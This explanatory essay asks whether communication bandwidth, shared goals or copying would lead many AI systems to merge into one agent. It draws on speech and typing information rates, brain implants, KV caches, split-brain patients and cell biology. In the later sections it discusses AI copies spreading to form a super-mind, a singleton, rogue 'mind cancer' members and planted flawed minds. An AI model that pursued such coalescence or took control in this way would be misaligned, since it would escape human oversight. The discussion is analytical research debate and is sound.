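# Communication bandwidth and how quickly AI systems could integrate into one agent

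## Human and machine communication compared, and what counts as one agent

Communication bandwidth is the amount of information a channel can carry per second. A speaker conveys at most a few tens of bits per second to another person, and nobody has found a way to raise that by much. AI systems have more options because they are software. One system can send another text, as a person would, but it can also send the numbers it computed while working on that text, the much larger set of numbers that holds what it has learned, or a complete copy of itself.

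Because of this difference, some writers on AI expect that large numbers of AI systems in close contact would merge into one agent (anything that pursues goals by choosing actions). Others expect many fast but separate agents, or think the systems' goals matter far more than the speed of their connections. The disagreement is partly about quantities that people often state loosely, and partly about the phrase "one agent", which can mean at least three things.

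### Bits, bandwidth and latency

A bit is the amount of information in the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely. *Similar information rates across languages, despite divergent speech rates*, a notice from the French national research agency CNRS, gives the example of guessing the next syllable, which takes one bit if there are two possible syllables, five if there are 32, and eight if there are 256. In general, identifying one of N equally likely options takes log₂ N bits.

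Real options are seldom equally likely, and a message that the receiver could have guessed carries little. Claude Shannon, who founded information theory in 1948, built this into his measure of information, the entropy:

H = −Σ p log₂ p

Here p is the probability of each possible message, and the sum runs over all of them. A fair coin toss has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bits, because its result is easier to predict.

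Bandwidth is the number of bits that arrive per second, and latency is the delay between sending a message and its arrival. A container ship full of hard disks has enormous bandwidth and a latency of weeks, while a tap on the shoulder arrives almost at once but carries very little information. Engineers can often trade bandwidth for latency, or the reverse. Paradromics, which makes brain implants, reports that the same device achieved more than 200 bits per second with a delay of 56 milliseconds and more than 100 bits per second with a delay of 11 milliseconds. Presumably the longer delay lets the software gather more signal before it produces an output.

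### Speech: 39 bits per second, or 13

For *Different languages, similar encoding efficiency* (2019), Coupé, Oh and colleagues recorded 170 native speakers of 17 languages reading the same 15 short texts aloud, each in their own language. They divided the number of syllables in each text by the time the reader took, leaving out pauses longer than 150 milliseconds. The average was 6.63 syllables per second, with a range from about 4.3 for the slowest reader to 9.1 for the fastest.

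They then calculated the number of bits per syllable from large collections of written text in each language. They used conditional entropy, which is the average surprise at a syllable for someone who already knows the syllable before it in the same word. Wilson's *Are some languages more efficient than others?* gives the formula as Σ p(x) H(Y | X = x), which is the entropy of whatever follows each syllable x, averaged according to how common x is. Basque had the lowest value, at 4.8 bits per syllable, and Vietnamese had the highest, at 8.0.

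Multiplying information per syllable by speech rate gave a mean of 39.15 bits per second, with a standard deviation of 5.10. People who speak languages with less information per syllable tend to speak them faster, so the 17 languages differ less in information rate than in speed. Coupé and colleagues suggest that speakers and listeners both avoid the extremes, because a dense language spoken fast would be hard to plan and pronounce, and might exceed what a listener can take in.

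The figure of 39 bits per second is probably too high as a measure of what a listener learns. The readers had rehearsed, and pauses weren't timed. More importantly, the method discounts only what a listener could guess from the preceding syllable, whereas a real listener also guesses from grammar, the topic and what was said in the previous ten minutes. The neuroscientists Zheng and Meister (2024) make this criticism in *The Unbearable Slowness of Being* and calculate a lower rate of 13 bits per second. They use a comfortable pace for an English presentation, 160 words per minute, with five characters per word and Shannon's 1951 estimate that English carries about one bit per character once the reader makes full use of context. Part of the gap between the two figures comes from the slower pace, and the rest from how much each method assumes the listener can guess.

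### Behaviour as a whole: about 10 bits per second

Zheng and Meister were after something broader than speech. They asked how much information there is in anything a person does, and went through close to a century of measurements to find out. The difficulty is deciding what counts as a different action, since a finger movement measured in microns has far more possible values than one measured in centimetres. Their answer is to fix a task. For a typist copying a manuscript, hitting a different key is a different action, and hitting the same key a millisecond later is noise. In symbols, the information is

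I = H(A) − H(A | C)

where H(A) is the entropy of the person's actions and H(A | C) is the part that remains unpredictable even to someone who knows the task and everything that has happened so far. For a typist who makes no errors the second term is zero.

An advanced typist produces 120 words per minute, or ten characters per second. At one bit per character, that is 10 bits per second. Meister explained the figure to The Transmitter, a neuroscience magazine, by saying that the typist could produce any of roughly 1,000 different strings of letters in the next second, and 1,000 is close to 2¹⁰. Zheng and Meister collected figures for many other activities.

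| Activity | Basis of the figure | Bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Memorising binary digits | 1,467 digits in five minutes | 4.9 |
| Pressing the right key when a lamp flashes | Reaction time against number of lamps | about 5 |
| Typing English | 120 words per minute | 10 |
| Inspecting a Rubik's cube before solving it blindfolded | 65 bits in 5.5 seconds | 11.8 |
| Memorising a shuffled deck of cards | 226 bits in 12.74 seconds | 17.7 |
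| Reading English | 28 to 45 characters per second | 28–45 |
| Recognising objects | Half-second glimpses | 30–50 |

The cube and card tasks separate taking in information from moving the hands. Blindfolded solvers split their time about equally between looking and turning, so slow hand movements are unlikely to be the whole explanation. The table's entries run from 5 to 50, with reading and object recognition well above 10, so the figure of 10 is better taken as an order of magnitude, which is how Zheng and Meister use it.

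Even with that latitude, the number is tiny. Zimmer (2024), reporting the study for the New York Times, put a high-definition video stream at about 5 million bits per second. Zheng and Meister estimate that the light-sensitive cone cells of one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second and the optic nerve up to about 100 million. The connections between parts of one person's nervous system therefore have millions of times the capacity of the channel between two people.

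Critics have mostly objected to the word "behaviour". Britton Sauerbrei, a neuroscientist at Case Western Reserve University, called the findings on conscious tasks "airtight", according to the university's *Med's Britton Sauerbrei examines a new study* (2025). But he objected that the count leaves out unconscious processes such as walking, which could raise the rate a great deal. Paradromics has estimated that describing the body's posture takes about 465 bits per second (14 × log₂ 10 × 10), assuming 14 major groups of joints, only ten positions for each, and ten recordings a second.

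That calculation gives too high a figure because it treats every posture as equally likely and each tenth of a second as independent of the last. A walker's joints move together, and a knee that is half bent now will still be nearly half bent a tenth of a second later. Paradromics also has an interest in a high figure, since it is developing an implant whose appeal depends on there being more in the brain to read. Still, Sauerbrei's point doesn't depend on the calculation. Staying upright on rough ground requires constant corrections that no typing test would measure, and a method that counts only what matters to a chosen task will give different answers for different tasks.

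Zheng and Meister anticipated a related objection, that the brain absorbs a great deal that people cannot report. They answer with the example of kittens raised among vertical stripes, whose visual cortex partly rewired itself to match. If the kittens learned perfectly that edges in their world lie within a 40-degree range instead of 180, they would have gained log₂(180/40), or about 2 bits, from weeks of exposure. Zheng and Meister also doubt a published report of one subject who seemed to memorise random-dot images at around 100 bits per second, because no later study has supported it.

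The dispute over walking matters less for communication between people, because nobody can send a friend the corrections their ankles are making. Anything one person deliberately tells another passes through conscious processing, which handles one thing at a time, and even Sauerbrei accepts the figure of 10 bits per second there. Meister told Scientific American that the puzzle would be considerably smaller if people had 1,000 thoughts in parallel, at 10 bits per second each. People don't think in parallel like this, and they follow one conversation at a time.

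### What brain-computer interfaces have added

Elon Musk has said that the long-term purpose of his company Neuralink is to speed up communication between brains and computers, because "we have a bandwidth problem". A wire into the brain should help if the mouth and fingers are the bottleneck. Zheng and Meister suggest that Musk could use a telephone instead, because they predict that his brain would still communicate with the computer at about 10 bits per second.

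A brain-computer interface (BCI) records signals from the brain and translates them into words or cursor movements. Popular Science's *39% of electrodes work after second ‘successful’ human Neuralink implant* reports that three volunteers in a Stanford study reached 1.4, 2.2 and 3.7 bits per second in 2017. Scientific American's *Brain implant allows people who are paralyzed to type using their thoughts* reports that an implant decoding attempted finger movements on an imaginary keyboard has since reached 110 characters per minute. Assuming one bit per character, that is a little under 2 bits per second.

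*Long-term independent use of an intracortical brain–computer interface* (Card, Singer-Clark and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough record of daily use. The participant, a 45-year-old man with amyotrophic lateral sclerosis (ALS), has 256 electrodes in the part of the cortex that controls speech. Over nearly two years he communicated 183,060 sentences at an average of 56 words per minute. That is about 5 bits per second, by the same conversion that gives the typist 10, while his cursor control measured 2.9 bits per second.

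In November 2026 a Shanghai team announced that a woman with ALS could produce Mandarin through two brain implants, one of which reads the signals for tones. Inside BCI's *Shanghai team uses a second, tone-reading brain implant to decode Mandarin speech* (2026) reports that this one patient produced about 80 characters a minute with attempted speech and 110 with silent speech. A Mandarin character is one syllable. Even at 8 bits per syllable, the top of the range Coupé and colleagues found, 110 characters a minute is under 15 bits per second, compared with 39 for ordinary speech counted the same way.

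The highest human figure comes from Neuralink. According to Tesla North's *From Paralysis to Neuroscience* (2026), the company says one user passed 10 bits per second with a cursor in his first week, compared with 8 to 10 for an able-bodied person with a mouse. However, cursor scores depend heavily on the test. *Comparison of Point-and-Click Performance Between the Brainfingers BCI and the Mouse* put ordinary mouse use at 4.8 to 6.4 bits per second, and the Brainfingers device, which needs no surgery, at 0.3 to 0.5.

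Perkins, Trumpis and colleagues (2026), in *Information transfer rate exceeds 200 bits/second*, obtained a rate of more than 200 bits per second with the Paradromics implant. This preclinical benchmark measures how much information the hardware can pick up, and no person has composed messages at that speed. Paradromics (2026) announced that its first human user began speaking through the implant in real time that year, choosing her own words and talking to her grandchildren by phone.

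By late 2026, implants have brought some paralysed people up to the rate of an able-bodied mouse user but have taken nobody clearly past it. This is weak evidence for a fixed ceiling, since the engineers were trying to restore lost abilities and their users were ill. But Zheng and Meister would expect this result, and Anthony Zador, a neuroscientist at Cold Spring Harbor Laboratory, told Scientific American that "no amount of neural engineering may be able to bypass" such a ceiling.

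### What an AI system can send

A language model is a neural network that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Its weights are the numbers, set during training, that hold what it has learned, and they stay fixed while the model is in use. Its internal state is everything it computes while processing a particular input. A model can transmit text, internal states, weights, or a full copy of itself, which consists of its weights, its current internal state, and any instructions or files it was working with.

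Meta's Llama 3.1 70B, released in 2024 for anyone to download, is an old model, but it is a convenient example because Meta documented its design in full. Its vocabulary has 128,256 tokens, so a token of its text can carry at most log₂ 128,256, or just under 17 bits, the figure if all tokens were equally likely. An ordinary token carries much less. English averages around four characters per token, which makes about 4 bits at one bit per character. At 100 tokens per second, the model would emit about 400 bits per second, roughly 30 times the rate of a human narrator measured the same way. Even using only text, AI systems can already communicate much faster than people.

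Internal states are bulkier. Llama passes each token through 80 layers of computation. In every layer it computes a "key" and a "value" for the token, two lists of numbers that the model uses when it processes later tokens: the key determines how relevant the earlier token is, and the value is what it contributes. The software stores these lists so that it need not compute them again, and the store is known as the KV cache. Each layer has 8 sets of keys and values, each list has 128 numbers, and each number takes 16 bits. For one token that makes

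80 × 8 × 128 × 2 × 16 = 2,621,440 bits

or about 2.6 million, where the factor of 2 covers key and value. The weights are larger again, about 70 billion numbers of 16 bits each, or 1.1 trillion bits. At the 262 million bits per second that Zimmer gives for a typical American home connection, the whole model would arrive in a little over an hour.

The 2.6 million bits are the storage a cache takes up, which is only an upper limit on the information it carries. So although 2.6 million is about 154,000 times 17, it doesn't follow that models could tell each other 154,000 times as much through caches as through text. Language also carries less than its upper limit. According to John D. Cook, who writes on applied mathematics, the 6,949 syllables of English would carry nearly 13 bits each if all were equally common, but they carry around 7. The gap is far wider in the brain. Zheng and Meister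 estimate that its synapses have room for about 50 terabytes, while a person who took in 10 bits per second day and night for 100 years would acquire less than 4 gigabytes.

Sending a KV cache along with its text can add no information in Shannon's sense. Llama computes the cache from the text and the weights by fixed arithmetic, so a second copy of Llama that receives the same text can compute the same cache, apart from rounding. Sending the cache does save the receiver some computing time.

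Cache entries could carry much more information than text when the sender has processed something that the receiver has not. Suppose one copy of the model has a 100-page contract in its input and writes a ten-token verdict on it. The verdict carries at most 170 bits. The ten cache entries that go with it also depend on the contract, and they have room for 26 million bits. But they cannot hold more information about the contract than the contract itself contains, which is only about 300,000 bits at Shannon's rate if it has perhaps 300,000 characters. Only experiments can show how much of that information another model could use.

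Copying an AI system to another computer often doesn't require sending the full trillion bits. If the receiving computer already runs the same model, it has the weights and needs only the current state. For a conversation of 100,000 tokens, the cache is 262 billion bits, but the receiver could rebuild it from the text, which is at most 1.7 million bits. People have no equivalent, because each person has a different brain. A transcript of everything one person has heard today would not put another person into the same state of mind.

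### Three senses of "one agent"

If many AI systems exchanged all this freely, whether they would be one agent would depend on which of three things we mean by "one agent."

Three things could make a group count as one agent. The first is shared information, which means every part of the group can act on what any other part knows. The second is shared goals, which means all the parts pursue the same outcome and each would accept a loss to itself to achieve it. The third is a single decision process, which means one procedure determines what every part does, rather than each part choosing for itself.

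People regularly have one of these without the other two. Two chess opponents share all the information relevant to the game because they see the same board and clock, but each wants the other to lose and each picks their own moves. Two members of the same chess team playing in separate rooms want the same result for the team, but neither knows how the other's game is going or has any say in it. A parliament can have a single decision process even when its parties keep secrets from each other and want incompatible things, because one vote produces one law that binds them all.

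AI systems can also share information without sharing goals or a decision process. For example, one copy of Llama might have instructions to buy a house at a low price, and another to sell it at a high price. Their weights are identical, so they share everything the model learned in training. If an engineer connected their caches, each could also draw on the other's instructions and reserve price, but their goals would still conflict. Someone would have to change the instructions to give them shared goals, and let a single procedure set the price for both to give them one decision process.

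The parts of a fully unified agent share information, pursue one set of goals and act on one decision process. Each of these is a matter of degree. A group can share most of its information, for example, or settle large choices centrally and leave small ones to its parts. Bandwidth directly affects information sharing, because it limits how much of what one part knows can reach the others in time to be useful. It affects goals and decisions less directly, because two systems with a high-bandwidth connection can use it to negotiate, to deceive each other or to copy each other's goals, and the bandwidth does not determine which.

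## The view that fast communication will turn many AIs into one mind

Some writers think AI systems will tend to become one mind, mainly because they can exchange so much information. In their view, minds that exchange enough information eventually stop being separate. The most detailed account of how this might happen, Sotala and Valpola's *Coalescing Minds* (2012), is about human brains. It uses the word "coalescence" for a process in which new connections join two or more brains until each mind can consciously recall whatever the others can.

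### A split-brain operation in reverse

Sotala and Valpola start from an operation for severe epilepsy in which surgeons cut the corpus callosum, the bundle of 200 to 250 million nerve fibres that joins the left and right halves of the brain. The operation can reduce seizures, but it also leaves each half with information that the other lacks. They take the result to be two conscious minds, each with its own knowledge, preferences and attention. They reason that adding fibres between two people's brains should therefore combine their minds into one, and guess that this would take at least millions of connections. The speech implant that Card and colleagues studied has 256 electrodes, so the hardware is still short by a factor of several thousand.

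Sotala and Valpola think a biological brain can support only one focus of conscious attention, so two brains joined by a direct link of this kind could think about only one thing at a time. If someone later removed the link, each brain would keep only what had passed into it while the two were connected.

Sotala and Valpola therefore prefer to connect the brains through an exocortex, a hypothetical artificial extension of the cortex (the brain's folded outer layer) that would work like another region of the same brain. At first, the cortex and exocortex could not interpret each other's signals. Each would have to learn from experience what the other's activity predicts. Sotala and Valpola compare this to learning a skill or recovering from a brain injury, and expect it to take days at the very least and more likely months or years.

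After that, the exocortex would take part in attention. This prediction relies on a theory called biased competition, in which rival interpretations of the input compete within each region of the cortex, and signals from other regions influence which one wins. Because the regions influence each other, they tend to settle on the same object at the same time, and the person attends to that object. An exocortex with enough connections would both influence the cortex and be influenced by it, so the two would share one focus. Memories would gradually spread into the device, much as they already move from the hippocampus to the cortex.

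The last step is to link one person's exocortex to another's. Sotala and Valpola suggest a standard interface that each person would learn once. Strangers could then connect immediately, just as two strangers can talk if both know English. The artificial hardware could also stop two trains of thought from disrupting each other while both wrote to the same memory. The merged mind would know everything either person knew and could attend to several things at once.

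This argument depends on three assumptions: that the regions of the cortex run variations of one general algorithm, that biased competition produces attention, and that the algorithm can already move information between regions. Decent evidence supports the first. When surgeons rerouted nerve fibres from the eyes of young animals to the region that normally handles sound, that region developed responses to images. But adults are less flexible, and Sotala and Valpola acknowledge that an adult who loses the region for colour vision does not regain the ability to see colour. For the third assumption, they cite animals that sleep with half the brain at a time. The half that was asleep has no memory of what happened during that time until both halves have been awake together.

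If one computer simulated the brains of Albert and Bob, no surgery would be needed. A programmer could connect one of Albert's neurons to one of Bob's as easily as to another of Albert's. This applies directly to AI systems, which are already software. But AI systems would also have to learn to use such connections, just as Albert's brain could not use a signal from Bob's neuron until it had learned what the signal predicts.

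Sotala and Valpola think minds would have good reasons to merge. An economist who merged with a physicist could notice connections between their fields that neither would have known to ask about. Members of a merged group would also have no reason to leave the work to the others. Competition might then spread the practice. If the best worker in a profession were a tenth of a percentage point more effective than the second best, and agreed to unlimited copying, every employer might choose copies of that one worker. Minds that gained a similar advantage from merging could multiply just as fast.

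Sotala and Valpola also list obstacles to merging. Two minds might agree on promoting communism and discover after merging that one is a Leninist and the other a Maoist. An enemy could build a mind with a hidden flaw and send it to join a rival group. Even in their most extreme scenario, groups of merged minds that have traded or stolen nearly all of one another's memories still differ in their ultimate goals. But they leave open whether a mind can take on another's memories without also taking on its values.

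### What split-brain patients show

The idea that connecting two minds could merge them into one is only as plausible as the claim that cutting the connection between the halves of a brain splits one mind into two. In a typical experiment, a patient who has had this surgery looks straight ahead while the word "hot" appears on the left and "dog" on the right. The left half of the brain, which usually controls speech, receives only "dog", and the patient reports seeing that word. With the left hand, which the right half controls, the patient draws a fire, so neither half has combined the words into "hot dog".

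However, the same patients behave normally in everyday life and report feeling unchanged. *Split-Brain* (de Haan, Corballis and colleagues, 2020), a review by researchers who disagree about these cases, concludes that perception is largely split while control of action stays partly unified. For example, patients can use either hand or speech to report accurately that a light flashed and where, even when it appeared on the far left or right of their view. Connections deeper in the brain may carry this information, or one half of the brain may pick up cues from small movements that the other half makes. The reviewers agree that the evidence can't yet settle whether such a patient has one consciousness or two. Sotala and Valpola presented the existence of two minds as a finding, but it is still in dispute.

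*An information integration theory of consciousness* describes a simplified model brain with one large conscious system, which becomes two smaller ones when the links between its hemispheres are cut. But de Haan and colleagues point out that this theory may itself depend on split-brain patients having two consciousnesses, in which case it would be circular to use the theory to show that they do.

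Newer results bear on how many connections unity requires. In *No disconnection syndrome after near-complete callosotomy*, Bekir, Hopf and colleagues (2025) compared three patients whose corpus callosum had been completely cut with a man who still had about a centimetre of his at the back. That part normally carries visual information, so they expected him to combine what he saw across the two halves of his brain, but not what he felt. In one test, they touched a finger on one hand of a blindfolded patient, who had to indicate the matching place on the other hand. The man with the remaining centimetre was right 10 times out of 10, while the other three scored 3 out of 8, 4 out of 30 and 0 out of 3. He showed no sign of disconnection in any other test either. In *Full interhemispheric integration sustained by a fraction of posterior callosal fibers*, Santander, Bekir and colleagues found that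 only the complete cuts caused widespread disruption of activity in the networks that span the two halves.

This supports the bandwidth view in one way, because a small fraction of the normal connection was enough. Bekir and colleagues also suggest a possible threshold, because an earlier patient who may have kept a smaller remnant did show some disconnection. The neuroscientist Christof Koch also expects a threshold for joining brains. Mind Matters (2025) reports his prediction that two linked people would stay separate as engineers added fibres, until at some number both minds would abruptly disappear and one new mind would replace them.

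But the man with the remaining centimetre is a single case, and each test had few trials. The researchers tested him about six years after his operation, while some similar patients tested within six months had partial disconnections, so his brain may have needed years to reorganise. His two hemispheres had also worked together for 22 years before the surgery. A narrow connection that can keep two halves of one brain unified might not be able to unify two brains with different histories.

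### Twins with connected brains

The closest thing to a test of joining two brains is the case of Krista and Tatiana Hogan, Canadian twins born joined at the head. A band of tissue connects their thalami, the hubs through which most sensory information reaches the cortex. According to The Walrus' *How Conjoined Twins Are Making Scientists Question the Concept of Self*, their parents noticed before leaving the hospital that a pacifier in one baby's mouth stopped the other from crying.

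Zohny and Savulescu (2024) summarise later reports in *When Two Become One*. Each twin can describe what the other's eyes see, locate a touch on the other's body, and move some of the other's limbs. Krista reacts to foods she dislikes when Tatiana eats them. The twins also say they talk to each other silently, although Zohny and Savulescu know of no experiment that has tested this.

Krista dislikes some food that Tatiana is willing to eat, which suggests that the twins share sensations but not preferences. *A case of shared consciousness* (2020) argues that they probably share some experiences while remaining two distinct subjects, though no practical test could show this directly. The twins have been connected since before birth, so lack of time to adapt can't explain why they are still two people.

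Someone who agrees with Koch could reply that the bridge is too thin, or in the wrong place. The thalamus mostly relays sensation, while goals and plans depend heavily on the front of the cortex. *Mindmelding*, a 2008 paper, describes a thought experiment in which one person's temporal lobes are joined to another's prefrontal lobes, fibre by matching fibre, so that the second person might experience what the first person's brain represents. Nothing close to that exists. In BrainNet, a 2019 experiment that Zohny and Savulescu describe, two people watched a game similar to Tetris and sent a third person their decisions about rotating a block, through magnetic stimulation of the third person's visual cortex. Engineers have so far built channels for simple instructions, and the twins remain the only well-known case of anything richer.

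### Bandwidth and copying fidelity

Alexander Gietelink Oldenziel, who writes on AI and mathematics, makes the general claim for AI in a short note, *Mindmeld*. He thinks communication bandwidth and copying fidelity (how exactly one entity can reproduce what another contains) matter most in determining whether cells, organisms, companies, ideologies or empires stay separate or fuse into a larger individual. AI systems exceed people on both by many orders of magnitude, so he finds it plausible that they will "mindmeld if left alone".

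Gietelink Oldenziel starts from the rate of speech, 39 bits per second. A modern fibre-optic cable carries up to 10 terabits per second, about 250 billion times as much. He adds that this is probably a wild overestimate for AI systems, because they may be able to process only megabits per second and because one model's internal states may not make sense to another, although training could help. Even one megabit per second would be about 26,000 times the rate of speech, so his argument still holds if the receiving system can use what arrives.

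The history of human organisations doesn't obviously fit the claim. Governments can communicate far faster now than in 1945, but the United Nations has grown from 51 members to 193. Gietelink Oldenziel could answer that faster cables did not increase how quickly each person can take in information. That is fair, but then empires and companies provide no evidence for the claim either, since no human organisation has had the kind of bandwidth he has in mind.

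In a separate essay, he applies the same idea to economics, arguing that people trade because of limits that AI may not have. People cannot share their internal states, they learn slowly, and they cannot use their brains for medicine while using them for law. Prices help because knowledge of what everyone wants and can produce is scattered, and contracts help because nobody can look inside another person to verify a promise. He sees little reason for a separate AI lawyer to sell its services if one AI could learn contract law and send the relevant weights to every other AI. He would expect AI systems to coordinate much as the two halves of a brain do, without trade, whereas economists tend to picture a future in which many AI agents trade with one another.

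The essay is persuasive about institutions that make up for ignorance, but markets and contracts also deal with conflicts of interest. AI systems that can read each other completely may still have incompatible goals, like the two copies of Llama with opposite instructions about a house. The comparison with the two halves of a brain assumes there is no such conflict, because both halves belong to one person. Transferring skills between AI systems would also take work, just as programmers who copy open-source software for free still have to make it work with their own code and check it for malicious additions. It would depend, too, on how well the systems can keep learning after their initial training.

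### Larger minds through cheaper coordination

The AI researcher Beren Millidge reached a similar view by studying neural networks. In a 2023 essay, he argued that brains and artificial networks represent the world in much the same way, as embeddings, lists of numbers that encode meaning. If so, a fairly simple translation could convert one mind's contents into another's format. Millidge thought that limited bandwidth for reading and writing was the only fundamental obstacle to direct communication between brains and AI systems, and that removing this limit would eventually allow hive minds made of both.

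In the same essay, Millidge predicted that AI systems on their own would instead multiply and specialise like bacteria, which pass genes directly to one another. As an early example, users of image generators were already exchanging small sets of additional weights and blending several of them to get a particular style. Sotala and Valpola also use bacteria as a model for minds that trade memories freely. But bacteria have traded genes for billions of years and are still separate organisms, so the comparison fits poorly with the expectation that such exchange will end in a single mind.

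By December 2025, when he gave a talk in San Diego, Millidge took seriously the possibility that AI systems would combine into much larger minds. He asked why no ancient empire ever took over the world, given that conquered land supplies the means to conquer more. His answer was coordination cost, meaning what a group spends on informing, directing, checking and motivating its members. A pharaoh who wants more land has to appoint a general, who may try to replace him, and then officials, who may keep the taxes. An AI could send a copy of itself and stay in constant contact with it. Millidge thinks this could remove the main limit on how large a single mind can grow, and he returned to the subject in a 2026 essay on transaction costs.

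Millidge compares the result to the change from single cells to animals. A bacterium has to do everything for itself, while a liver cell can specialise in the work of the liver. Minds inside a "super-mind" could likewise specialise much further than any person can. He also expects AI systems to monitor each other closely by reading each other's internal states, which would make deception difficult. He points out that engineers can already merge the weights of separate models.

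Millidge presented all this as speculation and described other outcomes. Minds might join temporarily, like slime moulds, whose cells gather to reproduce and later disperse. A super-mind might also suffer from "mind cancer", in which some members copy themselves at the expense of the whole. Communication delays would also limit its size. He thinks a singleton, a world with one decision-making agency at the top, is a likely final state, because he sees no way out of it once it exists.

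Millidge expects a super-mind to have values that many minds can accept, because it could grow only if others wanted to join it. A commenter on *when does competition lead to recognisable values*, the talk's version on the forum LessWrong, objected that minds can merge without agreeing on values. A mind that wants staples and has 1% of the bargaining power could merge with one that wants paperclips, and the new mind would care 99% about paperclips and 1% about staples. Another commenter doubted that super-minds would be fundamentally new, since people already form firms and communities whose members partly adopt each other's interests.

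### How cells pool their signals

Biologists know enough about how cells became parts of bodies to test Millidge's comparison. The account by Michael Levin, a developmental biologist at Tufts University, supports the bandwidth view better than the history of empires does.

Cells often communicate by releasing molecules that bind to receptors on the surface of other cells, which may or may not respond. Many neighbouring cells also have gap junctions, channels that connect the inside of one cell directly to the inside of the next. If an injury raises the calcium level in one cell, some of the calcium flows through the gap junctions and raises the neighbour's level as if the neighbour had been injured too, and nothing about the calcium shows which cell it came from.

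Levin concludes that cells connected this way partly lose the distinction between their own memories and their neighbours'. They have trouble keeping information from each other, and a cell that poisons its neighbour soon poisons itself. The connected group can also store information that no single cell has, such as how many heads the animal should grow. His laboratory tested this in planarians, flatworms that can regrow a whole body from a fragment. When the researchers briefly blocked the gap junctions in fragments with a drug, some grew into worms with a head at each end. After the drug wore off, they cut these worms again, and the pieces still grew two heads, although their genes had not changed.

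Levin explains cancer as the reverse process, in which a cell loses its electrical connection to its neighbours and goes back to treating the rest of the body as its surroundings. His group found that cancer-causing genes produced fewer tumours in tadpoles when the researchers forced cells to keep a normal voltage, even though the genes were still active.

There may be a parallel in AI systems. When one language model sends another a text message, the receiver can treat it as something another system wrote. If an engineer writes one model's internal state directly into another's KV cache, the new entries have no label distinguishing them from those the receiver computed itself. On Levin's account, the missing label would matter more than the number of bits, since gap junctions let through only ions and small molecules, while DNA and most proteins stay inside each cell.

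But the cells in Levin's experiments descend from one fertilised egg, so they had nearly identical genes before any channel opened between them. When cells have different interests, a channel can let one exploit the other. Breast and lung cancer cells that reach the brain sometimes form gap junctions with astrocytes, the cells that support neurons, and pass them a molecule that makes the astrocytes release substances that help the tumour grow.

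### What else cells needed to become animals

In biology, a "major evolutionary transition" is a change in which formerly independent organisms come to reproduce only as parts of a larger one. John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry introduced the idea in 1995, and their examples include the origin of animals and of insect colonies. Stuart West and three colleagues argued in 2015 that the members must cooperate, divide the work and depend on each other as well as communicate, and that there must be almost no conflict within the group.

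The usual explanation for low conflict is Hamilton's rule, which states that natural selection favours helping another organism when

rb > c

where b is the benefit to the recipient, c is the cost to the helper, and r is how closely the two are related. Genetically identical cells have an r of 1, so selection favours a sacrifice whenever the benefit exceeds the cost. A skin cell can give up reproduction altogether because the eggs or sperm carry the same genes. Nearly all animals begin each generation as a single cell, which restores r to almost 1 every time.

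Communication can't replace shared interests. The slime mould *Dictyostelium* is close to Millidge's picture of temporary merging. When food runs out, thousands of separate amoebae signal to each other chemically, gather, and build a stalk with spores on top. About a fifth of the cells die to make the stalk. If the amoebae come from different strains, some strains contribute less than their share to the stalk and more to the spores, even though all of them can receive the signals.

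Integration can start without communication. William Ratcliff and colleagues grew yeast in tubes and repeatedly kept only the cells that sank fastest. Within 60 days, the yeast formed snowflake-shaped clusters because new cells failed to separate from their parents. Each cluster therefore consisted of close relatives from the beginning.

Groups with less closely related members need some form of policing. Honeybee workers sometimes lay eggs, and other workers usually eat them. Even the human body, whose cells are almost perfectly related, needs policing. It limits how often most cells can divide, makes damaged cells destroy themselves and uses the immune system to kill many of those that don't, yet about one person in five still develops cancer.

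This research supports the copying half of Gietelink Oldenziel's claim more than the bandwidth half. Exact copies of an AI system resemble the cells of one body, and software can make copies with fewer errors than cells do. Systems from rival companies are more like the mixed strains of slime mould, and a faster connection between them wouldn't change that. The analogy is loose even for copies, because two copies of an AI can have opposite instructions, while cells with the same genes have the same evolutionary interests.

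AI systems may also be able to defend against mind cancer by inspecting each other's weights and internal states directly, as Millidge suggests. No animal has this defence, because cells can't read each other's genomes to find out which of them is about to become a tumour. To work, the inspection would have to catch members that had prepared for it, including the deliberately flawed minds that Sotala and Valpola worried about.

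## The view that shared goals, not bandwidth, make AIs one agent

In biology, shared interests seem to matter more than connection speed. Some writers on AI expect the same of machines. They think many AI systems become one agent when they pursue the same outcome, even if the connection between them is slow.

Shared goals could make AI systems one agent in two ways. In goal merging, systems with different goals agree to hand control to one system that pursues a compromise. In common origin, a company runs many copies of one model, and the copies have the same goals from the start.

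### Trade or merge?

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for early work on digital currency, set out the case for goal merging in *trade or merge?* (2008), a message to a mailing list. Dai began with two companies that want to cooperate. If they trade, they pay for bargaining and enforcing contracts, and they miss some good deals because each knows things the other doesn't. Merging avoids some of these costs but raises agency costs, which are the costs of managers and employees pursuing their own interests and of monitoring them.

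Two AIs would have the same choice, but Dai thinks merging would suit them much better. They could create a third AI that maximises a weighted average of their utility functions, and give it all their information and property. (A utility function assigns a number to every possible outcome, and an agent prefers outcomes with higher numbers.) The third AI would have no private interests, so nobody would have to supervise it afterwards. The original AIs would only have to check once, while building it, that it would pursue the agreed goal. Dai expects this check to be much easier than proving what code an existing AI is running.

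The AIs would therefore bargain over a joint goal, build and verify a successor, and transfer their resources to it. Very little of this requires high bandwidth. They could bargain by text for a month if necessary. The final transfer of information might be large, but it happens only once, so they could ship it on hard disks.

Dai concluded that any society of AIs might voluntarily merge into a singleton. Minds that can't merge but can modify themselves could get the same result by all adopting one combined utility function, perhaps with a trusted third party to enforce the agreement. Dai noticed that this second process might stop before it produces a singleton, because once only two groups are left, there is no third party to enforce an agreement between them.

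### A numerical comparison

Suppose two AIs each produce 100 units of value a year on their own, and 240 together if they cooperate perfectly. Cooperation is then worth 40 units a year. If they trade, they spend 12 of those units on monitoring and enforcement and lose another 8 to missed deals. If they merge, they spend 100 units once to verify the successor. For comparison, suppose two human companies with the same opportunities would lose 25 units a year to agency costs if they merged.

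| Arrangement | Yearly gain | Yearly cost | One-off cost | Net gain over 20 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trade | 40 | 20 | 0 | 400 |
| Merger of two companies | 40 | 25 | 0 | 300 |
| Merger of two AIs | 40 | 0 | 100 | 700 |

The companies should stay separate and trade. The AIs should merge if they expect to cooperate for more than five years, because the savings take five years to cover the cost of verification.

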